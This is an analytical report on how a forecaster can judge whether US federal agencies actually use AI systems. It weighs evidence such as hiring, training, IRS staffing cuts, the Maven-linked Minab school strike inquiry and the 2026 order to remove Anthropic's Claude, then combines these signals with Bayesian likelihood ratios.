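If the last count runs to April 2026, agencies were posting about 125 AI jobs a year, about 60 percent fewer than in 2024. The true drop may be smaller, because the earlier counts may include part-time jobs. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI uses listed in agency inventories rose by at least 40 percent, even excluding NASA and the Energy Department. A forecaster who relied on job listings would have expected federal AI use to shrink in 2025.

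The earlier rise in listings was also a doubtful sign of use. It followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which began a hiring drive for AI talent, so it partly reflected White House policy. Listings are an imprecise count of specialists because one listing can fill several jobs or none, and Brookings found that some recent postings for people to speed up AI adoption don't mention AI.

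One explanation for the mismatch is that agencies now buy AI that needs few specialists. An office can give ChatGPT to 10,000 people without hiring a machine-learning engineer. Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that he wanted the IRS to use more commercial AI products because they would be more cost-efficient than custom ones. This explanation fits chatbots better than more specialized systems, which someone still has to connect to an agency's data.

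Contractors do much of that work, and their engineers don't appear in federal job listings. Brookings found that contractors took part in 72 percent of deployed AI uses, while agencies developed the other 28 percent alone. Those shares leave out most of the 2025 inventory, because only about 1,600 of its 3,611 entries include development details. They also cover a single year, so they can't show whether contractors' share jumped in 2025, as it would have had to for contractors to explain the drop in listings. Among projects not yet deployed, however, the split is close to even, which Brookings suggests could mean that agencies are doing more of the newer work themselves.

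The wider staff cuts best explain the timing of the drop in AI job listings. The federal workforce shrank by roughly 216,000 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026). The administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees that year, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Agencies could hire no more than one person for every four who left. At the IRS, a hiring freeze also stopped officials from using a special authority to hire data scientists directly. Under these rules, AI listings would probably have fallen even if every agency had wanted more specialists.

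During a hiring freeze, AI's share of technical listings is a better guide than the number of AI listings. At the 2024 share of 8 percent, 160 AI listings would mean about 2,000 technical listings in total. If agencies posted more than 2,000, AI hiring fell faster than other technical hiring, and if they posted fewer, it fell more slowly.

Specialists still matter for custom systems. Between January and May 2025, the AI team under the IRS's chief technology officer lost half its staff and two contracts that supplied extra people. The officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 AI uses. Losing the people who maintain a system is a fairly strong sign of trouble for that system. Government-wide counts of job listings are little help in judging any particular system.

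### What the US Tech Force has delivered

OPM, the federal personnel office, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years at a time. It set a goal of 1,000 people for the first cohort. FedScoop's article *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports how many had started work by each of three dates.

| Date in 2026 | People at work | Share of goal |
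|---|---|---|
| May | 10 | 1% |
| June | About 60 | 6% |
| November | About 500 | 50% |

In May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on June 2 that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs were ready to hire. Officials blamed slow onboarding and the veterans' preference in federal hiring. Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) also reports that agency personnel offices were confused about how some of the usual hiring rules applied.

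Five hundred Tech Force members is about twice the number of people the Biden-era hiring drive brought in over roughly a year, according to figures in LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But that replaces only about one in 40 of the technology staff who left in 2025. Members also aren't necessarily AI specialists, and one could spend two years repairing a payroll system.

For a forecaster, the number of people the program has at work is much more informative than its goal, its number of candidates or the launch of a new branch. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes one such branch, a Pentagon track.

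### New kinds of jobs

In October 2025 the Army created a career field, known as 49B, for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* describes a phased start, with the first officers transferring from other fields. Because these officers are already in the Army, the change wouldn't show up in its headcount or in civilian job listings. When DefenseScoop (2025) reported on the new field, it was unclear how many officers the Army wanted.

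A year later, the Army inducted its first 10 robotics technicians, warrant officers who program, build and repair autonomous systems and fit them into combat operations. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Army created the separate specialty because special forces soldiers couldn't take on another complex skill. That reason is better evidence of use than the job title, since it suggests there was too much work for soldiers to do alongside their other duties. But the Army had been preparing the specialty since 2024, so a forecaster who waited for the induction would have learned about the demand two years late.

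Civilian agencies can create roles less formally. The Library of Congress has an "AI ops" role that handles operational work for staff who build AI tools on its platforms (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The need for this role suggests that employees are at least experimenting with AI regularly.

Counting new job titles would overstate growth, because titles are easy to change and some of the new ones only rename existing jobs. The State Department, for example, now has an acting director of "super intelligence workforce enablement", a title that uses the term the White House imposed in September.

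### Training that takes people off other work

Training is harder to fake than a job title because it takes people away from other work. At Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, Army instructors have been developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate the Maven Smart System. Training 10,000 soldiers this way would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's full-time work. Commanders have little reason to give up that much time for software their units don't use.

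The U.S. Army also plans to add Maven to the core curriculum of its staff college for mid-career officers, so that graduates know the systems their units already have. Changing the core curriculum is a larger commitment than offering a stand-alone course, because the college usually has to cut or shorten something else. Writing Maven into doctrine, the military's written guidance on how to fight, would be an even larger commitment, because units across the Army would then have to plan and train around it.

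But the training came after people had started using the system. Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's Maven training plan, said units were getting the system so fast that the Army needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. A new course is therefore more useful as evidence that a system will last than as an early sign of adoption. Much of the Army's program was also still planned in early 2026. Instructors had held a week of classes for future trainers in February, but the operator course wasn't finished. The number of soldiers who complete it will be better evidence than the announcement.

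*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps' wider Maven licensing also covers the reserves. Licensing is weaker evidence of use than training, because people can be given an account without spending any time on it.

The only public training figure for GenAI.mil counts sign-ups. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waitlist, DefenseScoop reported. That is about 3 percent of the 1.5 million people he said were using AI. Some of the 50,000 may never have attended, and those who volunteer are probably keener than their colleagues. General chatbots take little training to use, so the low share isn't evidence that the other 97 percent had stopped using the chatbot.

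Mandatory training reaches staff who wouldn't volunteer for it. The State Department, for example, gives new foreign service officers a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them. But a required course can become a formality. Agencies also sometimes train people because they can't hire. IRS officials told GAO that they wanted more data scientists and engineers but had to rely on training existing staff.

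Suppose 40 of every 100 military systems in use have a required training course, compared with 8 of every 100 that aren't in use. If a system has a 20 percent chance of being in use, finding such a course would raise that chance to about 56 percent, and confirming that none exists would lower it only to about 14 percent.

### Did AI replace anyone?

No public audit appears to show that a federal agency's headcount fell because AI took over the work. To show this, an auditor would need evidence that the AI was in use before headcount fell, that the lost jobs were ones it could do, and that the work did not get slower or worse. In the Permits Office example, the team of 40 handles 200 applications a day with the chatbot's help. If the team shrank to 25 and still handled 200 a day, with no more errors or delays, the chatbot would be a plausible reason.

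The IRS is the best agency to examine because it lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and its leaders have given AI much of the credit for coping. But the cuts began shortly after the January 2025 inauguration, before Treasury's push to adopt AI. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would help make up for the losses, according to FedScoop. Treasury announced an AI strategy in July and in August ordered its technology offices to begin using approved AI tools immediately.

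The way people left also doesn't fit replacement by AI. According to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS offered deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts. It also dismissed recent hires, who had less job protection. Departures therefore depended largely on whether people accepted an offer or had joined recently. Those who left included AI experts.

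Much of the work also suffered:

- The number of examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy.
- Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds*.
- The backlog of tax returns grew by about a third during 2025. Federal News Network's *Amid staffing cuts, IRS sees overtime hours spike* reports that the inspector general blamed both the staff cuts and a 43-day government shutdown.

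The IRS moved some technology staff into jobs examining returns and answering taxpayers, which would have made little sense if AI were already doing that work.

Heckman (2026), in *‘Less people and better results:’ IRS says filing season goals met*, reports that IRS leaders pointed to the agency's performance in the 2026 filing season as proof that it could manage with fewer people. Brookings disputes this, citing processing backlogs and reduced phone help. Total tax revenue doesn't show who is right, since it rose 13.2 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2025, mostly because of individual income taxes, even as enforcement weakened.

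AI is most likely to have replaced some labor in phone service, because IRS voice bots and chatbots were already handling millions of sessions before the cuts. Yet the agency's 2027 budget request includes 1,132 new hires, partly to staff its telephone line. In the same request, the agency proposes 4,875 staff reductions without specifying which jobs would go, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). The IRS says it needs better technology to sustain its performance with fewer people, but this plan isn't evidence that AI has already made up for cuts.

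The IRS also had not worked out how many people it needed. Government Executive (2026) reported in March that no empirical assessment supported the staffing level of about 75,000, although the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, said he felt good about it. Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that by October Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS", but the agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year and its headcount had barely changed.

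Payroll dates can create a false link between AI and job losses. Many federal employees who took deferred resignation stopped working months before their pay ended on September 30, 2025. Headcounts therefore dropped that autumn, soon after GSA announced its cheap chatbot deals in August. The employees had agreed to leave before the deals existed, but anyone comparing only the two dates might conclude that chatbots had replaced them.

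Agencies across the government refilled 20,600 of the jobs that people left through deferred resignation. OPM responded that about 85 percent of the departures had no replacement, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. A refilled job is decent evidence that AI hadn't taken it over. An unfilled job is ambiguous, because colleagues or contractors may be doing the work, or it may not be getting done.

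Staff cuts can still push an agency toward AI. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department technology official, said in October 2026 that the department no longer had the resources to keep a person checking every AI task, so it would have to let the tools do the work and report back. Rogelberg reports that Jacob Glassman asked a short-staffed team at the Pentagon to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil, and that the team told him the report was its best in five years. A forecaster could therefore treat deep cuts as a weak early sign that the remaining staff will turn to general chatbots.

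Staff cuts can make an agency less likely to use a specialized system. The IRS has a model for choosing which tax returns to audit first, but an official told GAO that the agency might never deploy it because the program might not have enough staff left to do the audits.

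## Incidents, audits, replaced systems and forced removals

A system can hardly make a mistake in live work, or be hard to remove, unless people use it, whereas contracts, approvals and budget lines can exist for a system nobody has opened. This evidence tends to come late, but a single confirmed case can nearly settle whether an agency uses a system. For example, if an incident is 20 times as likely for a system in use as for one that isn't, a confirmed incident raises the probability of real use from 20 percent to 83 percent. Incidents are much less helpful for estimating how heavily an agency uses the system, or whether use is growing.

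### Why reported incidents can fall while use grows

The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly the product of four quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The Permits Office team uses its chatbot to check 200 applications a day, or about 50,000 in a working year. The other figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
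|---|---|---|
| Applications checked | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Errors made | 500 | 800 |
| Chance that staff detect an error | 20% | 15% |
| Errors detected | 100 | 120 |
| Chance that the office discloses a detected error | 10% | 5% |
| Errors reported | 10 | 6 |

Use doubled, but errors rose by only 60 percent because the chatbot had improved a little. Reported errors fell by 40 percent because the same reviewers had twice as many applications to check and caught a smaller share of the mistakes, and because the office became less willing to publish the ones they caught. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the office was abandoning the chatbot.

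It is just as easy to mistake a rise in reported errors for a rise in use. If an inspector general starts looking into the chatbot in year 3, detection and disclosure will both jump, so reported errors will rise even if use stays flat.

In principle, a forecaster could estimate use by dividing the number of reported errors by the other three rates, but outsiders rarely know any of them. If the forecaster's guess for each rate is half the true value, the estimate of use will be eight times the true figure.

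Severe harm is easier to count because people notice it whoever caused it, but finding out what part the software played can take months or years, as in the most serious military case.

### Maven in the Iran war

Officials say Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The military struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system.

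*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports an even larger claim from Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the two weeks were ten eight-hour working days, that would be a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. The figure comes from the vendor, and it isn't clear how much work other people do before and after those four hours.

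The strike totals count any strike in which Maven had some part, which could range from displaying a map to suggesting the target.

On February 28, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the number killed range from 157 to at least 175, most of them children. Air Force Times reported that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside its compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

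In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said that a military inquiry had reached a preliminary finding of US responsibility. Press accounts of what went wrong have since diverged:

- Officials initially thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times.
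- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.
- In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how an analyst had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information.

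Palantir denied responsibility. Its spokesperson said that the company doesn't answer for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

The Pentagon has not published findings that could settle the matter. According to KEYT, lawmakers said the investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command held on to it. Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days. The inquiry was still unpublished on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

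A forecaster can conclude that the military uses Maven in combat without waiting for the findings. Palantir disputes its responsibility for the data but not Central Command's use of its software, and Sankar has talked openly about how it speeds up strike planning. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The answer matters greatly for judging the strike, but Maven counts as in operational use either way.

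The AI's role in the strike is much less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That could mean an AI model picked the building out of an image, or that the software passed along an entry that had sat in a military database for years. In the first case the AI made the error, and in the second it helped people act faster on an old one. Sankar denies that AI picks targets. The retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, though a person can approve a target without checking it properly.

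If staff had stopped checking for outdated intelligence because they expected Maven to do it, that would be strong evidence of integration, because it would mean they had changed how they worked to fit the software. CNN's account suggests haste instead. If officials ignored warnings on the screen, they relied on the software too little. Both accounts could be true of different people, and the platform that showed the warnings may not have been Maven.

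The people giving these accounts also have reasons to favor them. Commanders face less pressure when people blame software, and Palantir has large contracts to protect.

### What auditors and records requests found in civil agencies

Civil agencies can also learn from outsiders how their own staff use AI. In 2021, GAO reported on facial recognition at federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. One agency told GAO that its employees didn't use systems owned by other organizations, such as state governments or private companies. It then polled its employees and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches on such a system.

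Fourteen agencies reported using such outside systems, and 13 of them didn't track which ones their employees used. Much of this use would not have appeared in contract records, because an officer could use a free trial or ask a state police force to run the search. The agency's managers didn't know what employees were doing, so their denial, even if honest, was poor evidence that nobody was using the technology.

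The immigration agency ICE had disclosed that it used a scoring tool to help decide whether to detain people after an arrest, but not how it had changed the tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the software the year before so that it no longer recommended release. The New York Civil Liberties Union then obtained records for the New York area through a freedom of information request. The records showed that ICE released about 47 percent of people it considered low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3 percent over the next two years or so. The group sued in 2020.

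Officers ran the tool routinely, so any measure of use would have been high. Yet it had little influence on whether people went free, because officials had removed one of the tool's possible answers. The tool followed fixed rules and was much simpler than a modern AI model, but the same problem can occur with either. A high user count or an inventory entry marked as deployed can't rule it out.

VA publicly promoted its chatbots, but in January 2026 its inspector general warned that its health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The service had authorized two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, for use with patients' health information. The inspector general was concerned that an error in a summary of a patient's record could affect diagnosis or treatment.

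In the incident formula, the chance that VA would detect and disclose an error was low however much clinicians used the tool, so a forecaster could have learned almost nothing about use from zero reported incidents. The warning was better evidence of use, because inspectors seldom examine the patient safety risks of a tool that no clinician uses.

Audits are a poor way to estimate how common AI is across government. Auditors choose topics that worry them or Congress, so an agency they haven't examined may use just as much AI as one they have. Their reports can also come out years after a system went into use. Audits are most valuable for finding systems that agencies left off their lists of AI systems, such as the identity checks that IRS officials didn't know involved AI.

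### How well incident databases cover government

Several organizations collect reports of AI failures from around the world. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles.

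Both databases depend heavily on the press, so an error that an agency detects but doesn't disclose won't appear in either. US agencies have no general duty to report AI failures to them. Classified systems and small errors in office work are especially hard to cover. A chatbot that misreads 800 permit applications may not attract reporters the way a fatal strike or wrongful arrest does.

Databases also define incidents by harm or the risk of harm, so the 1,000 facial recognition searches might not qualify, even though they revealed more about use than most news stories do. One entry can describe a single wrongful arrest or a benefits system that wronged thousands of people, so the number of entries is a poor measure of scale.

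An analyst can estimate a database's coverage by listing government failures found in audits and court records and checking how many the database includes. If it includes 3 of 20, its coverage is about 15 percent. If it has 12 government entries in all, that would suggest about 80 failures in total. The analyst should leave out entries that exist only because reporters wrote about the audit, since these would make coverage look higher than it is. The estimate would still miss failures that neither auditors nor reporters found.

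These databases are useful for finding individual cases. A forecaster who finds an entry about an agency can read the original reports to see whether staff were using the system in live work or only testing it. Finding no entry should hardly change the estimate.

### When a new system replaces an old one

An agency that switches off its old system gives up its fallback, which is a bigger commitment than buying a new system or running both side by side. Suppose the Permits Office keeps its old checking software after it gets the chatbot. Staff who dislike the chatbot can continue as before, and outsiders can't easily tell how many do. Once the office shuts down the old software, every application has to go through the chatbot or a person.

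Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" IT systems that the military used to analyze data, Defense One reported. In March he had described a narrower change, in which Maven brought together targeting work that had been spread over "about eight or nine systems". He said people had moved the results between those systems by hand.

Neither statement named the systems. "Replaced" could mean that the Pentagon had turned them off, or that people in one command had stopped using them, in which case the military could return to any that were still running. Stronger evidence would be a list of names with shutdown dates, canceled maintenance contracts or withdrawn security approvals.

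CSIS gives some detail that makes the claim more believable. In 2024, Maven at Central Command drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources said the number had since grown significantly. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. His percentages are probably a figure of speech, but they help explain why staff would be reluctant to go back to the old way of working.

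The move of the GAMECHANGER policy search tool to GenAI.mil is easier to verify. In a notice dated June 23, 2026, CDAO named the old tool, the platform it was leaving and the date support for the old version would end (June 26).

This is good evidence that GenAI.mil now performs a function that staff used before it existed, but weaker evidence that staff wanted the change. CDAO's reasons for the move all concerned access: GenAI.mil is open to all employees, users would be more likely to see notices there, and the tool could reach new customers. A forecaster would learn more from the number of policy searches before and after June 26. If that number held steady, most users probably moved with the tool. If it fell by half, many may have found another way to look things up.

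Partial replacement can last for years. At VA, most hospitals kept the old health record system long after the first hospital switched to the new one.

### The order to remove Anthropic's models

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Agencies that used Claude, such as the Defense Department, had six months to phase it out.

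The order was close to a natural experiment in dependence, because it applied to one supplier from a known date and for a reason unrelated to how useful staff found the product. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude in it through Maven, according to press reports that CSIS cites. The Pentagon evidently couldn't, or didn't want to, stop using it at once.

Spending records showed almost none of this. USAspending listed only one government contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). But Anthropic said national security agencies used its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

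On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent a memo on removing Claude. CBS News reported that commanders would have to take steps involving systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. The memo is better evidence of how widely the Pentagon used Claude than of how heavily, because instructions meant to catch every possible use may cover systems where Claude did very little.

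| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| March 6 | Davies gives the Pentagon 180 days, until September 2 |
| March 26 | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks Trump's order and one of the Pentagon's two risk designations |
| April 2 | Davies issues a new memo with another 180 days, until September 29 |
| August 27 | The California judge permanently blocks that designation |
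| September 10 | The Pentagon's technology chief says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation |
| October 11 | Palantir's technology chief says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's models |

Breaking Defense compared the two memos and found that the deadline had moved from August 27 to September 29. The California ruling may explain the change, although a later deadline usually suggests that removal is difficult. The April memo came a week after the ruling and was almost identical to the first, except that it omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lawyers may have wanted a new document that didn't rest on the blocked designation, in which case restarting the 180 days was a side effect.

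Approved exceptions would be clearer evidence of use. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a process for units that wanted to keep Claude for longer. They had to show that the work was critical to national security and had no viable alternative, and only Davies could approve a request. A list of approved exceptions would identify the systems that depended most on Claude. The process itself shows only that officials thought such systems might exist.

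People disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude. Before the order, an official admitted that doing so quickly would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Capacity reported that Defense Department users expected replacement to take up to 18 months because they would have to rebuild connections to other software, retrain tools and retest systems.

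But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. The magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains how both could be right. Installing an approved model on a classified network takes minutes, but getting the approval and rebuilding what people have made around the old model takes much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that staff used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than as an agent acting on its own. They had also learned its typical mistakes, and a new model would make different ones.

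Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military users were stalling the move away from Claude and others were preparing to return to it, because they expected the dispute to end. Their behavior is good evidence that they valued the product. It also makes the speed of removal harder to interpret, since an office that could have switched in a week may have waited for a settlement.

The Marine Corps committed early to not using Claude in Maven. One of its program directors said so on March 20, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. This was a statement of policy and doesn't show how much the Marines had used Claude before.

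By September 10, about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the technology chief. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If so, the users' estimate of 18 months was far too long for most systems. But Michael didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. If it was a share of systems, the remaining tenth could have included the hardest to change. Two weeks after the original deadline, the Pentagon still hadn't finished.

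Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. He is well placed to know about Palantir's own software, where Michael had said the change was finished months earlier, but less so about the remaining tenth. Palantir markets the ability to switch between models, so a smooth change is good for its business. If a new model had made more mistakes for a few weeks, outsiders would probably not have heard.

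The test worked less well in civil agencies. GSA removed Anthropic from its USAi platform and its government-wide purchasing list, then restored it after the March ruling, so the period in which agencies had to prepare for losing Claude lasted only about a month. The episode did help identify some users. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* names the health department, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and national laboratories as having tested or integrated Claude. The law firm doesn't separate the tests from the integrations, and a forecaster would need that distinction.

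The court rulings matter here mainly because they determined who had to go through with the removal. Anthropic won in California, where the judge found that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights, and lost in Washington, where the appeals court decided whether a second law allowed the designation. None of the rulings was about how much the government depended on Claude, so they aren't evidence of whether agencies could manage without Anthropic's models.

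The Pentagon's choice of replacements is more revealing. According to Sankar, it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that users can run themselves. Michael claimed that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had a political reason to say so and may have exaggerated, but the Pentagon still went to the trouble of getting several new models onto classified networks during a war. If staff had hardly used Claude, it could have removed the model without replacing it. The Pentagon seems to have depended much more on having a language model than on using Anthropic's in particular.

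## Combining the signals in a forecast

A forecaster studying one system usually has several signals, such as a second order, a security approval and a user count, and can combine them using Bayes' rule. The forecaster starts with how often similar systems have come into use, then adjusts that figure for each signal.

### One example in full

Suppose the Permits Office awards a contract for a custom AI system that checks building plans, and a forecaster wants to know whether the system will be in real use two years later. Here, "real use" means that at least a tenth of the intended users work with the system in a normal week.

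The starting figure, or prior, comes from past cases. About 30 percent of the CASE tools had any users after a year. A new defense AI prototype has perhaps a 16 to 50 percent chance of reaching production, and some production systems go unused. A prior of 20 percent is therefore reasonable for a custom system. It should be higher for a general chatbot, since most large agencies have already given one to thousands of employees.

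The forecaster converts the prior to odds by dividing the chance of use by the chance of no use, so a prior of 20 percent becomes odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio, and converts the final odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the final odds.

Two years after the award, the office has placed substantial repeat orders and granted the system an authorization to operate (ATO) for real work rather than a test. An inspector general has also checked the logs and found regular use. The ratios here are illustrative judgments because nobody has measured them.

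| Step | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Substantial repeat obligations | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Production ATO | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Independently checked usage | 8 | 8 | 89% |

This calculation treats the signals as independent, but repeat orders and an ATO often follow from the same decision to move beyond a pilot. Suppose that, among systems with repeat orders, 91 of every 100 in use have an ATO, compared with 70 of every 100 that aren't in use. Once the forecaster knows about the orders, the ATO multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The final odds are then 5.2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 84 percent.

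The correction is small here because the usage check has the most influence on the estimate. Without that check, the correction would lower the estimate from 50 percent to 39. Overlap is most misleading when every signal is weak. A forecaster who gave a ratio of 1.5 each to a press release, a news story about it, a vendor's statement and a contract ceiling would go from 20 percent to 56 percent, even though all four reflect a single award.

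A lack of new orders also counts as evidence, and it counts for more as time passes. The shares below are invented.

| Time since first order | Systems in use that have reordered | Systems not in use that have reordered | Ratio if no new order | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 5% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 1 year | 60% | 30% | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 85% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

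If the Permits Office had an ATO and a favorable usage check but no new obligations after a year, the original calculation would give odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 70 percent instead of 89.

### Suggested weights

The table below covers the main signals. A "mission system" is software for a particular part of an agency's work, such as targeting or benefit claims.

| Signal | What it measures | Timing | Easy to inflate? | Blind spots | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
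|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or ceiling | Intentions | Leads use | Very | Later orders | 1–1.2 | 0.9–1 |
| Repeat orders, mission system | A second decision to buy | Around first use | Not very | OTAs, subcontracts, secret awards | 1.5–3 | 0.4–0.7 after a year |
| Renewal, general chatbot | A second decision to buy | Lags | Yes, if nearly free | Very small purchases, resellers | 1.2–3 | 0.8–1 |
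| ATO, civil agency | Acceptance of risk | Leads | Not very | Host platforms | 1.5–2.5 | 0.2–0.3 if confirmed, 0.6–0.8 if just not found |
| ATO, defense | Acceptance of risk | Leads | Not very | Nearly all are unpublished | 1.5–2.5 | 0.2–0.3 if confirmed, 0.8–1 if just not found |
| FedRAMP approval | Security of the vendor's service | Leads | Somewhat | Host platforms | 1.1–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Program of record, defense | Plans for lasting funding | Lags | Not very | Most systems in use | 3–5 | 0.8–0.95 |
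| Operations budget, civil agency | Running costs | Lags | Not very | General chatbots | 2–4 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Inventory entry marked deployed, civil agency | The agency's own label | Lags by up to a year or more | Somewhat | Sensitive uses, much research | 2.5–5 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Official user count, general chatbot | Usually, people who have ever logged in | Lags by weeks | Very | Depth of use | 1.5–4 | 0.8–1 |
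| Official user count, mission system | Accounts or users | Lags by months | Yes | What people do with it | 2–5 | 0.8–1 |
| Independently checked usage | Use itself | Lags by a year or more | Not very | Systems that nobody checks | 5–12 | 0.9–1 |
| High use in a random staff survey | Use of any AI tool | Lags by months | Somewhat | Which system people use | 1.2–2 | 0.5–0.9 |
| AI hiring | Demand for specialists | Either | Yes | Contractors | 1–1.3 | 0.9–1 |
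| Required training, mission system | Staff time | Lags | Not very | Informal learning | 3–6 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Training, general chatbot | Interest | Either | Yes | People who need no training | 1–1.5 | 0.9–1 |
| Staff cuts that officials credit to AI | Often, budget decisions | Either | Very | Why people left | 1–1.2 | 1 |
| Old system shut down | Loss of the fallback | Lags | Somewhat | Systems that replace nothing | 3–8 | 0.8–0.95 |
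| Incident in live work | Use itself | Lags | Not very | Undisclosed errors | 10–30 | 0.95–1 |
| Trouble removing the system | Dependence | Lags | Not very | Systems nobody tries to remove | 10–25 | 0.95–1 |

Announcements get almost no weight because the four nearly identical $200 million agreements led to very different results. Repeat orders deserve more weight, but the IRS paid substantial sums for an email system it didn't use, so even large payments don't justify a likelihood ratio much above 3. When a chatbot costs a whole department a dollar, a lack of new orders is very little evidence that it isn't being used.

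Security approvals are most informative when they are missing, though the range for a missing FedRAMP approval is wide because a model can run under its host platform's approval. Program-of-record status is most informative when it is present, because officials don't often fund an unused system for years. Its absence means little, as the Maven Smart System showed. An operations budget in a civil agency is similar but slightly weaker evidence, because an agency can pay to keep an idle system running.

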